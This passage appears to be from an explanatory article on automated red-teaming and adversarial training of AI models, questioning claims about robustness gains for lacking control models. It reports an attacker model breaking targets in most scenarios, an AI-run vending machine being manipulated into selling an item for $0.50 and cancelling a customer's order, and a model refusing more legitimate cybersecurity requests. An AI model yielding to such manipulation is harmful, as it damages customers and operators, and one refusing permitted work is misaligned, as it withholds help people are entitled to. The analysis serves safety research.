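It is also unclear how well an automated attacker substitutes for human attackers. In one test, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, but Anthropic had earlier found that human experts consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

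### Comparisons without a control model

Developers' tests are more realistic than putting 40 harmful requests to a small chatbot, because they use finished models, working tools and tasks with many steps. Some of their attacks also work outside the test environment. After trying attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red got the real machine to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

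These reports rarely include a control model trained in the same way but without the adversarial prompts. Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, and so does each new Claude or GPT model from the one before. A more capable model may be better at recognizing a trick, but Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so the true effect of Gemini's adversarial training could be larger or smaller than 47 points.

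The same problem affects claims about the training's side effects. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 became robust without losing ability or refusing more requests unnecessarily, but gives no figures for this in its account of GPT-Red. Shi and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5's high score on a public leaderboard, which shows that a robust model can be competitive, but not how Gemini 2.5 would have scored without the training.

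New models also vary in whether they refuse more or fewer legitimate requests than their predecessors. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injections better than Sonnet 4.6 but refuses more legitimate requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer unnecessary refusals. Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training.

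Anthropic's browser test ran the same models with and without the extra safeguards, so the fall from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 measures the effect of the safeguards. To measure the effect of adversarial training in the same way, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included adversarial prompts, attack each copy afresh, and give both the same ordinary tasks.
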